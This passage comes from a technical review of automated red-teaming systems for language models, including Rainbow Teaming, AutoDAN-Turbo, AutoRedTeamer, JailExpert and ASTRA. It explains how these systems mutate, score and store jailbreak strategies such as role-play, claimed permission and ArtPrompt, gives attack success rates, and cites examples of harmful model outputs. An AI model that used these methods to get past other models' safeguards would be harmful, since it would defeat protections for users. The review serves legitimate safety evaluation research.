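5. **Comparison.** Llama 2 70B, now acting as judge, reads this answer beside the answer to the cell's current prompt and decides which is more harmful. It does this several times with the order swapped, because language models may favour a text for its position. The prompt that wins the majority keeps the cell.

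In the paper's example of one round, the parent is a role-play prompt about criminal planning, and the target cell is the one for fraud and misspellings. The details that follow are invented. Suppose this cell starts with a misspelled request for help with a scam, which the target model refuses. The mutating model changes the crime in the parent prompt to a scam and misspells some words. The target model responds to the new prompt with general remarks on how such scams work. The judge finds this more harmful than a refusal, so the new prompt replaces the old one.

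Some rounds later, the system draws the same cell again, with a parent in which the user claims official permission. The mutating model changes the subject to fraud and adds misspellings but keeps the claim of permission. The target model now gives a detailed answer, and the judge prefers it. The cell's prompt has now been replaced twice, and the archive no longer contains the role-play version.

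The cell is still labeled "misspellings", although the claim of permission may be the main reason the prompt works. Rainbow Teaming has no step that would catch this. The system chooses the cell before it generates the prompt, so it doesn't need a classifier to sort prompts, which Rainbow Teaming notes could be inaccurate. But this means the style label records only what the mutating model was told to do, as with WildTeaming's assigned tactics. One of the paper's two success measures checks whether the response matches the hazard label, but neither checks whether the prompt matches the style label.

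### What Rainbow Teaming found

Samvelyan and colleagues report the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of prompts in the final archive that draw an unsafe response, not the share of all attempts that succeed. A typical run has 2,000 iterations of 16 prompts each, so the system can generate up to 32,000 candidates to fill 100 cells. A high ASR therefore means that the search eventually found a successful prompt for nearly every cell.

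With GPT-4 judging the responses, the final attack success rate was about 92% against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. On a sample of 100 responses, GPT-4 agreed with the human annotators 81% of the time, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other (83%).

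Rainbow Teaming also tested whether it helps to start from attacks in other cells. One variant wrote every prompt from scratch, and another drew the parent prompt only from the target cell. Both did worse than the full method against Llama 2-chat 7B, so the search evidently benefits from using attacks on one hazard as starting points for attacks on another. This complicates the taxonomy, because prompts in different cells often share an ancestor and perhaps a mechanism.

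Samvelyan and colleagues also compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, using the same attacking model for both. Rainbow Teaming had more successes under both classifiers used to judge the results, but the counts differed widely between classifiers. Llama Guard labelled 66 Rainbow Teaming prompts as successful, covering 41 requests, and 14 PAIR prompts, covering 11 requests. JailbreakBench's own classifier labelled only eight Rainbow Teaming prompts as successful, covering seven requests, and one PAIR prompt.

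Prompts kept about half their success rate, on average, on models they weren't developed against, but the rate varied widely. Prompts developed against Llama 3 succeeded 82% of the time against Mistral 7B, while those developed against Mistral succeeded 10% of the time against Llama 3 and 1% against Llama 2. An archive therefore describes the weaknesses of one target, and a developer may learn little from its filled cells about a better-defended model.

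### The similarity filter and the judge

Samvelyan and colleagues ran the system with and without the similarity filter. The table includes two of their diversity measures. Self-BLEU measures how much the prompts in an archive share word sequences, and the compression ratio measures how much a standard compression program can shrink the archive, with repetitive text shrinking more.

| Measure | With filter | Without filter |
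|---|---|---|
| ASR, judged by GPT-4 | 92% | 99% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Compression ratio (lower is more diverse) | 3.10 | 6.35 |

Without the filter, the system copied its most effective prompts into many cells. The archive still had 100 labelled cells and an almost perfect ASR, so it would have seemed the better result from those two figures alone. A full grid is therefore weak evidence of diversity unless someone also compares the prompts.

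The filter is fairly crude. It compares a prompt only with its parent, so two cells can end up with similar prompts from different parents. It also counts shared words, so the same trick in new wording can pass.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the judge's comparisons with Llama Guard's probability that a response was unsafe. The attack success rate rose when measured by Llama Guard but fell when measured by GPT-4, which suggests that the search was exploiting Llama Guard's mistakes. Updates also became rare once the score approached its maximum of 1, whereas a judge that compares two responses can still prefer the more harmful one when both are unsafe.

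### Training on the archive

For safety training, the researchers generated 15 archives of attacks against Llama 2-chat 7B, trained the model to refuse the prompts in 12 of them, and tested it on the other three. The attack success rate on these three, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 92% to 0.3%. Scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

When Rainbow Teaming was run again on the trained model, however, the ASR rose back to 39%. The new run used the same ten hazards and ten styles, so the model had learned to refuse the old prompts but was still vulnerable to new ones in the same categories. The test on held-back prompts greatly overstated the model's safety because those prompts came from searches against the untrained model, whereas a real attacker would adapt to the trained one.

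### What the successors changed

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removed the limit of one prompt per cell. Every prompt whose response has an estimated probability above 0.6 of being unsafe enters the cell without displacing another. Scoring each response separately also takes less computation than comparing it with everything already in the cell. The mutating model writes 20 candidates at a time, and a BLEU filter keeps a varied subset.

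Against Ministral-8B, RainbowPlus collected 10,418 prompts on average, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. When Dang and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell, the ASR on one dataset was 95.55%, compared with 54.36% for Rainbow Teaming. On HarmBench, RainbowPlus had an average ASR of 81.1% across 12 models, 3.9 percentage points higher than AutoDAN-Turbo, which uses a growing list of strategies instead of a fixed grid.

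The larger archive improves diversity less than its prompt count suggests. The reported diversity score, about the same as Rainbow Teaming's, covers only the version with one prompt per cell, because scoring the full collection would have taken too much computation. It therefore doesn't measure how varied the roughly 100 prompts within each cell are. The BLEU filter works on each new batch, so near-copies from different batches could accumulate.

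The ASR comparison has a weakness too. RainbowPlus uses one version of Llama Guard to guide the search and a larger version to measure success. Samvelyan and colleagues found that a search guided by Llama Guard's score gets a higher success rate when Llama Guard judges the results than when GPT-4 does. Some of RainbowPlus's lead may come from the same effect.

*PersonaTeaming* (2025) provides some evidence that a grid of styles doesn't guarantee varied attacks. Its baseline, apparently RainbowPlus, asked the model for every style in the grid, but the most characteristic words of the successful prompts mostly pointed to one style, historical scenarios. The paper's own method adds personas, so the model that mutates the prompts writes as a particular person, such as a political strategist or a stay-at-home mother. Personas with red-teaming expertise brought in more strategies.

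In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) use the search to train several attacking models, each specialising in part of the grid, and use the archive to store training examples. They argue that word counts and embedding similarity are poor measures of diversity because they can miss differences in strategy, so they reward an attacker during training for exhibiting the requested hazard and style. This addresses the labelling problem in Rainbow Teaming, although the system can still make mistakes in recognising the style.

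Wang and colleagues report 27.63% better coverage of the grid than earlier ways of training attackers, and a 25.97% higher QD-score, which is usually the total quality of the solutions across all cells. They tested the method on models up to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat. Their grid combines 14 hazards from Llama Guard 3 with an extended version of Rainbow Teaming's list of styles. It is larger than Rainbow Teaming's grid, but people still wrote its categories in advance.

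### Why the grid cannot grow

Rainbow Teaming uses a fixed list of categories at every step. The system chooses a cell in the grid, writes a prompt for it, compares that prompt with the one already there, and keeps the winner. Every prompt therefore has a category, whereas DBSCAN can label a point as noise and leave it out of every cluster.

The search can still find a new technique by chance. If the mutating model happened to encode a request in another notation and this drew a more harmful answer, the prompt would take the place of the one in its cell. But it would be labeled with the style the system had asked for, perhaps slang or emotional manipulation. Someone would have to read the prompt to notice that it worked in a new way, and the next successful prompt in that cell might replace it.

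The ten styles omit several mechanisms, including encoding and WildTeaming's fixed tactic of dictating the answer's opening words. The original list of hazards lacks privacy violations, defamation and false information about elections, all of which Wang and colleagues' version includes. A developer could have an archive with a working attack in every cell and still learn nothing from it about these missing mechanisms and hazards.

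People can extend the grid by hand, but the work multiplies. An eleventh style adds ten cells and needs its own examples for the mutating model. A third dimension with ten values would turn 100 cells into 1,000. Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed categories as a limitation and suggest that future systems could discover them automatically. They also acknowledge that the grid limits the number of prompts and that the method needs a lot of computing power. A run typically took about two days on a cluster where they had access to 128 to 256 high-end processors.

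### Searching for categories of ordinary queries

Rahn and colleagues instead look for failures that can occur even when nobody is attacking the model. Developers want a chatbot to follow a character specification, a list of principles such as "The assistant should not be sexist." A model that follows these principles in tests may still break them occasionally once millions of people use it.

A fixed set of test questions is too small to catch rare failures. Methods that optimise individual prompts find failures, but often with wording that no user would type. Rahn and colleagues therefore search for categories, written in plain language, that each cover many possible queries. A category consists of one or more attributes. For example, "The query asks about a red object" and "The query contains a spelling mistake" together form a category that includes a misspelled question about the price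 of a fire engine.

The number of failures to expect from a category depends on how common it is as well as how often it causes trouble:

expected violations = total queries × share of queries in the category × violation rate

If a chatbot receives 100 million queries, one in a million falls into a given category, and 30% of those lead to a violation, the developer should expect 30 violations. A test set of a few thousand questions would almost certainly miss that category.

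These categories describe the conditions under which the model violates a principle, which takes the place of the hazard. The conditions may include the topic, language, tone and requested format. Most of the users in these categories want nothing forbidden, so the categories are not attack classes in the usual sense. The principles are still fixed in advance. Rahn and colleagues used 12 from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. These cover discrimination, illegal and unethical behaviour, cruelty, abuse of the user, conspiracy theories, hostility to humanity, self-preservation, and claims to have a body or a life history.

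### How a category gets its score

The researchers collected 1.4 million user queries, about 85% of them from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, the logs that WildTeaming used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described each query with ten attributes. The researchers then trained two small language models on these data: a category generator, which proposes realistic categories, and a query generator, which writes realistic queries for a given category.

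To score a category, the system samples 16 queries from the query generator, sends each to the target model, and passes the responses to a reward model that estimates how badly each one violates the principle. The score of category c is the average over its k queries x₁ to xₖ and their responses y₁ to yₖ:

R(c) = (r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂) + … + r(xₖ, yₖ)) / k

The paper illustrates this with three queries from users who can't get into a Wi-Fi network. Two responses suggest ways of breaking into the network and score 6.4 and 5.8. The third suggests asking airport staff and scores 0.3. The category's score is the average, (6.4 + 5.8 + 0.3) / 3 ≈ 4.2. One bad response to an oddly worded query can't raise the average much, so a high score requires the failure to recur across different wordings.

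The reward model learned from pairs of examples in which GPT-4.1-Mini had picked the worse violation. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which converts a difference in scores into a probability:

P(A is worse than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A difference of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73%, and a difference of 4 to 98%. Only differences are meaningful, so a score above zero doesn't by itself show that the model violated the principle. Each principle has its own reward model, and scores for different principles aren't comparable.

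Some users directly ask for sexist jokes or criminal advice, and a search for high scores will find these queries. To exclude them, a separate filter model rates how innocent each query is. If the rating falls below a threshold, the system gives the response the minimum score regardless of its content. Raising the threshold moves the search from openly provocative queries to harmless ones.

### Two ways to propose new categories

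The first algorithm, category-level reinforcement learning (CRL), trains the category generator to produce higher-scoring categories. It samples categories in pairs, and if one scores 4.2 and the other 1.0, training makes the first more likely and the second less likely, in proportion to the 3.2 difference. The researchers trained on the highest of the 16 query scores rather than the average because they found that this produced better final averages. CRL never trains the query generator, so the queries continue to resemble those of real users.

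The second, query-category iteration (QCI), keeps a pool of the five worst query-response pairs found so far and requires no training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lists five attributes that the queries in the pool share. QCI then tests 240 new queries, 40 from random categories and 200 from subsets of the five attributes, with 40 for each subset size from one to five. Any that score higher than current members of the pool replace them, and the cycle repeats. A high-scoring query with only two of the attributes may displace one with all five, so irrelevant attributes tend to drop out.

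Rahn and colleagues acknowledge that QCI quickly settles on a region that depends heavily on its starting queries, so they run 15 searches in parallel and report the best category found.

### The numbers

Rahn and colleagues compared the two algorithms with random sampling from the untrained category generator, which roughly imitates ordinary use. Each method could send up to 102,400 queries to the target. The table shows the average score of the best category for two of the four models in this comparison.

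| Target | Principle | Random sampling | CRL | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AI supremacy | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Illegal activity | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Religious discrimination | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | Illegal activity | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | Religious discrimination | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

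Both algorithms beat random sampling on every model and principle tested. On Llama, the only model tested on all 12 principles, CRL beat QCI on 11. QCI usually needed fewer queries to find a good category, so it may suit a red team with a small budget.

These scores don't measure how often innocent users get bad responses, because the researchers ran this comparison without the filter. For the principle against abusing the user, the best category CRL found for GPT-4.1-Mini tells the model to be rude and aggressive and adds Spanish profanity. Finding such categories shows that the search works well, but they are close to ordinary jailbreaks.

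The evidence about innocent queries consists mainly of examples from filtered runs. These runs also cover Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, bringing the total to seven models, all superseded by October 2026. Opus 4.1 suggested staging accidents for insurance fraud when asked for brief lists of grey-market (unofficial but legal) business ideas in the car trade. GPT-4.1-Mini included improvised weapons in lists of useful items for surviving prison. Claude Sonnet 4 answered requests for funny names for women's courses with sexist stereotypes.

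### Which attributes matter

For a few categories, Rahn and colleagues measured how often a specific behaviour occurred, with GPT-4.1-Mini as judge. One category was queries in Russian asking for a given number of drawbacks of Paris, based on the experiences of tourists who suffered from them. Claude 3.5 Haiku described migrants as a problem in 29.2% of its responses to these queries. The researchers then changed one attribute at a time, such as replacing Russian with Ukrainian or Paris with Rome. All 20 changes lowered the rate.

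That is good evidence that each attribute contributes to the failure. It also means the search found a local peak, and the model may show the same prejudice at lower rates across a much wider range of prompts. A developer who reads the category literally might fix only the answers about Paris in Russian.

The researchers also examined a category of requests in Chinese for short, casual essays about the Spring Festival, which Claude Sonnet 4 often wrote in the voice of someone remembering a childhood in China. They removed the category's attributes one by one, each time dropping the one that mattered least. The demand for concise instructions went first and the requested length second, while the festival remained to the end. A red team could use this procedure to shorten a category before recording it.

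In their summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Rahn and colleagues suspect that these combinations arise because developers train models on separate datasets for different purposes. A model may then learn accidental links between, say, a language or a list format and a certain kind of content. They don't test this explanation.

The Spring Festival example also shows how much a category depends on the reward model. The principle forbids the assistant to imply that it has a life history, but someone who requests a casual essay may want one with a human narrator. Llama's timelines of the distant future often predict that AI will rule humanity, which is not the same as advocating it. The search finds whatever the reward model scores poorly, so a person still has to decide whether each category describes a real failure.

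### Coverage, readability and duplicates

Rainbow Teaming's coverage is easy to state because the grid has 100 cells and a developer can see which ones contain a working attack. Another laboratory can use the same grid and compare results cell by cell. The results don't cover attacks outside the grid, but developers can see what the grid includes.

Abstractive red-teaming can find categories that nobody would have put in a grid, such as Russian-language complaints about Paris. However, it has no fixed total of categories against which to measure coverage. Each run ends when the query budget runs out and returns the best category found, so it may miss many others in which the model violates the same principle. The experiments also don't estimate what share of real queries falls into a category, although the expected number of violations depends on that share. The realistic generators make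 absurd categories less likely, but a combination of ten realistic attributes can still be extremely rare.

Rainbow Teaming's labels are short and familiar, which makes the archive easy to read. They are less useful for classifying a new prompt, because a label such as "word play" leaves much to the reader's judgment and the prompts in the cell may not match it. Rahn and colleagues' categories work more like definitions, so a person can check a new query against each attribute.

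This holds for QCI's categories, which have five attributes each. CRL tends to keep adding attributes as the score rises, and some of its categories have more than ten. Rahn and colleagues note that the queries in these categories also become more alike late in training. By then the category is partway back to the single optimised prompt that the method was meant to avoid.

Rainbow Teaming uses a similarity filter to keep near-duplicate prompts from wasting cells. In abstractive red-teaming, by contrast, similar queries are expected to share a category, so 20 rewordings of one question count as one finding.

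Categories can still duplicate each other, and so can the attributes within a category. The five attributes of one Llama category are all requests for the social attitudes of the early 20th century, worded slightly differently. This category produced sexist advertisements. Another Llama category concerns the roles of family members, and a third concerns Chinese poems about traditional family values. All three lead to stereotypes about women's place in the home, and a red team could reasonably count them as one failure or three. Neither algorithm compares finished categories, so whoever reads the results has to decide.

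## AutoDAN-Turbo and AutoRedTeamer: strategy libraries that add entries as they run

A strategy library is a stored list of attack methods that a red-teaming system consults before an attack and extends when it finds a new one. It can therefore include kinds of attack that its designers didn't list, which Rainbow Teaming's fixed archive can't. The system can also carry what it learns from one request or target to the next, whereas PAIR starts afresh with every request.

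A library that adds strategies as it runs needs a test for whether a strategy is new. The test should be strict enough to exclude rewordings of the same trick but loose enough to admit real discoveries. The system also needs a way to merge or remove entries, because otherwise the library can only grow.

### How AutoDAN-Turbo learns a strategy

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDAN-Turbo*, built a system that starts with an empty library and needs no human-written strategies. It works in a loop:

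1. **Attempt.** An attacking model writes a prompt for a harmful request, and the target model answers it.
2. **Score.** A third model, the scorer, rates how far the answer fulfils the request. The system keeps trying until the score passes 8.5 or it has made 150 attempts.
3. **Comparison.** The system takes two attempts. If the second scored higher, it treats whatever changed between the prompts as a strategy.
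4. **Summary.** A summarising model reads both prompts and writes a name and a short definition for the change. The better prompt becomes the example.
5. **Storage.** The system files the strategy under the embedding of the target's answer to the weaker prompt.
6. **Retrieval.** When the target later gives a similar answer, the system looks up the strategies filed under the closest matches and picks those that once raised the score most.

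In a warm-up phase, the attacker works on 50 requests without any strategies, and the system compares random pairs of logged attempts. The system then makes five passes through HarmBench's 400 requests, using the library and comparing each attempt with the next. The researchers freeze the library before the final test.

Step 5 organises the library by how the target reacts rather than by how the attacks work. If a target refuses one request by citing the law and another by expressing concern for the user, the system could file much the same trick under both refusals. This makes sense for an attacker deciding what to try next, but it doesn't help a person see which entries belong together.

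The attacker uses retrieved strategies according to how much they raised the score in the past. If the best one raised it by more than 5 points, the attacker uses that strategy directly. If the gains lie between 2 and 5, the attacker may combine several strategies. If they are all below 2, it is told to avoid those strategies and find something else.

A combination of strategies can become its own library entry. The paper's lead example, "Expert Testimony & User Experience Combo", supports a request with both an expert's endorsement and reports from satisfied users. A library that accepts combinations can keep growing for a long time, since 73 strategies form 2,628 possible pairs.

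With Llama-3-70B as the attacker, AutoDAN-Turbo had an average ASR of 57.7% on HarmBench across eight target models from 2023 and 2024, compared with 33.1% for Rainbow Teaming. A version with a smaller attacker used an average of about 7 queries per successful attack, compared with 53 for PAIR, but this count excludes the queries used to build the library.

### Who decides that a strategy is new

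Liu and colleagues define a strategy as text that leads to a higher score when added to a prompt. Any increase in the scorer model's rating is enough for a strategy to be considered for the library. A summariser model then checks whether the strategy is new, using the names and definitions already in the library and an instruction not to duplicate them. The researchers left the example prompts out of the summariser's input to save computation.

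There is no similarity threshold like WildTeaming's, and no person reviews the entries. If the summariser misses a match, it will add the same strategy under a second name.

The comparison in step 3 is also weak evidence that the named strategy works, because two prompts usually differ in several ways. If the second prompt adds a fictional setting and also drops a word that had triggered the refusal, the summariser may attribute the gain to the fictional setting. The method does not test the strategy alone before storing it, and the recorded gain comes from that one comparison.

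The method section describes no step for merging or deleting entries, so a duplicate or useless strategy stays in the library, although the attacker may rarely retrieve it.

### How large the library gets

The final number of strategies depends heavily on the model used. A run with Llama-2-7B produced 21, one with Llama-3-70B produced 56, and one with Gemma-7B produced 73. Despite its larger library, Gemma-7B had a slightly lower average ASR than Llama-3-70B (56.4% against 57.7%). The 17 extra entries may be finer divisions of the same strategies, or the larger model may use a shorter list more effectively.

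A transfer experiment gives better evidence of what the library's growth adds. Liu and colleagues tested the library of 21 strategies with seven attacking models on seven targets, measuring the ASR first with the library frozen and again after letting it grow. The table shows five of the 49 pairs.

| Attacking model | Target | Strategies after growth | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
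| Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-70B | 21 | 41.3% | 41.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | Llama-3-8B | 23 | 44.7% | 47.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | Llama-2-7B | 34 | 33.4% | 34.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-70B | 33 | 58.8% | 60.5% |
| Gemini | Llama-2-7B | 35 | 33.8% | 36.4% |

Llama-2-7B, the model that had built the library, found no new strategies against any of the seven targets. The other six attackers added 2 to 14 strategies each. On average, they added about eight, and the ASR rose by about 2 percentage points. The gain had little to do with the number of strategies added. In one case the ASR rose by 3.2 points with two new strategies, and in another it rose by 1.1 points with 13.

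Changing the attacker model made a much larger difference. With the same 21 strategies, the ASR against Llama-3-70B was 41.3% with Llama-2-7B as the attacker and 58.8% with Llama-3-70B as the attacker.

These results suggest that a library stops growing when its attacker and summariser can no longer produce new strategies, even though many possible strategies may remain. In a second experiment that supports this, the researchers let the system run until it had gone 3,000 iterations without a new strategy, then supplied seven from published papers. The library grew by 12 to 14 entries, so the system must have found at least five more itself. The ASR rose by 4.2 to 8.1 points.

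Supplying the same seven strategies at the start added only seven to nine entries to the final library and raised the ASR by at most 2 points. The library's final contents therefore depend on the order in which the system receives its material, so two labs running the same software could end up with different libraries.

A long stretch without new entries could be used to decide when to stop a run, but the researchers used it only to time the injection. Their main results include no plot of library size during a run and no count of how often the attacker uses each strategy.

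### AutoRedTeamer: attacks from the research literature

AutoDAN-Turbo learns mainly from its own attempts. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also learns from papers in which other researchers publish new attacks. It has two agents, one that maintains the library and one that uses it to test a model.

The first agent begins with a few known attacks and the papers that describe them. It searches the academic database Semantic Scholar for work on jailbreaks from the past year. It scores each paper on how novel its method is, how much it differs from attacks already in the library, and how successful it is reported to be. For papers that score above a threshold, the agent proposes attacks that work without access to the target's internals. It also proposes attacks that combine ideas from several papers.

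Claude 3.5 Sonnet then writes code for each proposal, and the system tests it on part of HarmBench. If the ASR is below 30%, the agent revises the code. The system adds passing attacks to its library.

This is a stricter test than AutoDAN-Turbo's, because every attack has to work on a set of requests before it enters the library. But the 30% threshold doesn't measure novelty, and the only check for duplicates is the agent's judgment when it scores papers and writes proposals. Two attacks that work the same way can both pass if their papers describe them differently. The AutoRedTeamer paper describes no later step that merges or removes attacks.

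The starting library had four entries:

- PAIR;
- ArtPrompt, which hides sensitive words in pictures made of text characters;
- a collection of human-written jailbreaks;
- a prompt by a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny.

The paper lists eight additions in its main text but describes 13 in its appendix, so the final library had either 12 or 17 entries. Seven of the 13 closely match styles in Rainbow Teaming's fixed grid, including role-play, word play and uncommon dialects. The agent devised two others itself, one based on obscure cultural references and one on logic puzzles.

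These entries are of different kinds. PAIR is a generator, role-play is a mechanism, and the collection of human-written jailbreaks is a catch-all class. The library works as a toolbox, but its number of entries is not a count of attack classes.

### How the memory chooses an attack

The second agent can start from a risk the user states briefly, such as "hate speech". One component breaks the risk into specific scenarios, and another writes test prompts for them. For each prompt, a language model called the Strategy Designer picks an attack from the library. If the target refuses, the Strategy Designer can apply another attack to the modified prompt. Separate components judge the responses and replace prompts that have drifted from the original risk.

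The Strategy Designer relies on a memory with three parts:

- past test prompts and the attacks used on them, which the system searches by embedding similarity;
- the success rate, cost and number of uses of each attack;
- the sequence of attacks already applied to the current prompt.

The memory also records how well combinations of attacks have worked. The Strategy Designer uses these records to choose attacks, but also tries some little-used ones, and writes a reason for each choice. Its language model decides how to balance successful attacks against untested ones, whereas the bandit that Zymet and colleagues added to WildTeaming uses a formula.

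Against GPT-4o, the full system had an ASR of 69%. The ASR fell to 43% without the memory of past combinations and to 12% when attacks were selected at random. The Pliny prompt alone reached 37%, so adding attacks to a library can evidently lower the ASR if the system has no good way to choose among them.

### The HarmBench gain and the 46% cost reduction

Zhou and colleagues compared AutoRedTeamer with other methods on 240 HarmBench requests.

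| Target | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | AutoRedTeamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 60% | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 76% | 69% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 81% | 96% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 2% | 28% |

According to the AutoRedTeamer abstract, its ASR against Llama-3.1-70B is 20% higher. In the table, it leads AutoDAN-Turbo by 15 percentage points, or about 22% in relative terms. AutoDAN-Turbo did better against GPT-4o and equally well against Mixtral. AutoRedTeamer's clearest improvement was on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the next best method, the Pliny prompt, reached 14%.

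The paper also claims a 46% reduction in computation but doesn't show the calculation. The figure matches the difference in model calls per test prompt on Llama-3.1-70B, where AutoRedTeamer used 14 and PAIR used 26. AutoDAN-Turbo needed only eight calls per prompt, but it had already used about 60,000 to build its library, compared with 82 for AutoRedTeamer. AutoRedTeamer also ran for longer than PAIR, taking 4 hours 25 minutes compared with 1 hour 36 minutes. The 46% therefore probably describes only the reduction in calls per prompt relative to PAIR.

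### The 314 risk categories

In a second experiment, AutoRedTeamer received only the names of 314 risk categories and wrote its own test prompts. The categories come from the AIR taxonomy, which draws on government regulations and company policies. They are hazards rather than attack methods, so a system could cover all 314 without finding many kinds of attack.

Zhou and colleagues compared the results with AIR-Bench, a set of human-curated prompts for the same categories. AutoRedTeamer had the higher ASR, with 90% on Llama-3-8B compared with 21% for AIR-Bench. Part of the gap arises because AutoRedTeamer revises a prompt after the target refuses it, while AIR-Bench prompts are fixed.

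The main evidence for the claim that AutoRedTeamer matches the diversity of human-curated prompts is a map of embeddings of successful prompts from three randomly chosen groups of categories. AutoRedTeamer's prompts cover much the same area as AIR-Bench's and a wider area than PAIR's. General-purpose embeddings largely reflect topic, so the map is better evidence of varied subject matter than of varied attack mechanisms.

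### How much do the extra attacks add?

AutoRedTeamer tested smaller versions of its library against Llama-3.1-70B. The four starting attacks alone had an ASR of 75%, the attacks that the agent added had 78% without those four, and the full library had 82%. Tripling or quadrupling the library raised the ASR by 7 points.

Even that gain may not require the whole library. Zhou and colleagues tested the most successful combinations separately, and the best one, the Pliny prompt with ArtPrompt, reached 83%, matching the full system on this target. Both attacks were in the library from the start. The researchers chose this pair after seeing the results, so its score is somewhat inflated.

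Attacks with a lower ASR may still be worth keeping, because they might work against a different target or after a developer has fixed the weakness that the stronger attacks exploit. Zhou and colleagues tested the smaller libraries on only one model, so their results can't show whether this is true.

The AutoRedTeamer paper also shows how often the system uses each attack, which few papers report. Its charts compare the attacks chosen for the first tenth of the HarmBench prompts with those chosen for the last tenth. Later in the run, the system more often chose the Pliny prompt, the human-written jailbreaks and an attack that shows the target a few worked examples. It rarely chose PAIR or historical scenarios as a second step, because they used too many resources or seldom succeeded. Rarely chosen attacks stay in the library, so a person auditing it would still have to read them.

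### JailExpert: grouping stored attacks by their shift in meaning

A long library is easier to use if its entries are grouped. JailExpert, the system in *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants*, collects successful attacks from four existing methods and groups them. Each record contains the original request, the full attack prompt, the pattern that turns the request into the prompt, and counts of past successes and failures. The starting collection for each target had 163 to 328 records.

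JailExpert groups the records by the embedding difference mentioned earlier, which the researchers call semantic drift. For a request I, an attack prompt J and an encoder Φ, it is:

Δ = Φ(J) − Φ(I)

In a hypothetical example, one request has the embedding (2, 1) and its attack prompt has the embedding (5, 5). A request on a different topic has the embedding (−1, 3), and its attack prompt has (2, 7). Subtracting each request's embedding from its prompt's gives a drift of (3, 4) in both cases, so JailExpert would group the two prompts together even though their embeddings are some distance apart. In practice, the subtraction removes only part of the topic's effect, because a jailbreak's wording and the request's topic affect each other.

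The researchers judge the grouping by its silhouette score, which is high when items lie much closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. They then choose the most frequent and most successful pattern in each group to represent it.

For a new request, JailExpert applies every representative pattern and measures how well each result fits its group. It tries the best-fitting results first. If a representative fails, JailExpert tries a similar record from the same group that has a good history. Afterwards it updates the counts and adds any new successes.

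The grouping shortens the search but doesn't remove any records, so the collection keeps growing. The paper's main text doesn't give the number of groups, which makes it hard to tell how far the method compresses the library.

There is also some evidence that the representatives lose information. When the researchers stopped JailExpert from trying other records after a representative failed, its ASR fell noticeably. The choice of representative mattered when JailExpert could make only a few queries, but it mattered less as JailExpert tried more groups. An auditor who read only the representatives would miss attacks that succeed where the representatives fail.

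The groups may not correspond to mechanisms. All the starting records come from four attack algorithms, and the researchers' main evidence for the grouping is that drift separates these algorithms well. Drift may therefore be sorting prompts partly by which algorithm produced them, for instance by the long templates that are common in one algorithm's prompts.

JailExpert does clearly benefit from a more varied library. The researchers ran it with records from each of four sources separately, then with all four together.

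| Source of the records | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeChameleon (encrypted requests) | 26% | 58% | 72% |
| GPTFuzzer (altered templates) | 42% | 87% | 52% |
| ReNeLLM (rewriting and nested scenarios) | 71% | 59% | 78% |
| Jailbroken (a set of known jailbreaks) | 85% | 84% | 51% |
| All four | 97% | 96% | 96% |

A different source did best on each target, and the full collection beat the best single source by 9 to 18 points, more than AutoDAN-Turbo usually gained by adding to its library. One likely reason is that the four sources work in different ways, whereas a system that extends its own library tends to produce variations on existing entries. The variety of entries may therefore matter more than their number.

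### Should a library keep its failures?

*ASTRA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that keeps failed strategies as well as successful ones. The system draws a lesson from every attack and files it by the judge's score. A full success (10 out of 10) goes into a library of effective strategies, a partial success (above 5) into a library of promising ones, and anything lower into a library of ineffective ones, as a warning.

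The researchers removed one library at a time and measured the average ASR across five targets. It was 71.9% with all three libraries and 58.6% without the effective strategies. Removing the failures lowered it to about 65%, roughly the same as removing the partial successes.

*ASTRA* also charts library size against the number of queries, which AutoDAN-Turbo's main results do not. All three libraries start empty and grow steadily. The library of ineffective strategies grows fastest at first, then slows as the system finds strategies that work. *ASTRA* presents the continued growth as a sign that the system is still learning, but the libraries would also grow if the system kept storing new descriptions of strategies it already had.

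This growth hardly affects the attacking model, but a person who wants to check the library has to read all of it. ASTRA retrieves nine strategies per request, three from each library, however many it has stored. Retrieving more raised the ASR at first, but the benefit levelled off.

### Successors that merge and prune

Several systems from 2026 limit their libraries. The simplest method lets a language model decide what to keep. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026), on attacks against AI agents that search the web, a model receives the current list of strategies with instructions to merge similar ones, remove ineffective ones, add no new ones and stay below a maximum number. The prompt template has a slot for the strategies but none for their results, so the model may have to guess which are ineffective. Because of the maximum, the size of the list is also a setting, like k in k-means,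 rather than a finding about attacks.

*TRACE* (2026) describes a more specific rule for attacks on AI agents. After a new strategy succeeds, the system removes details of the task, such as file paths and targets, and keeps the pattern of interaction. It merges the strategy with an existing entry if both follow an equivalent pattern and suit compatible situations. Otherwise it adds a new entry. Removing the details should prevent the same trick from being listed separately for each task, although the result depends on how the system determines whether two patterns are equivalent.

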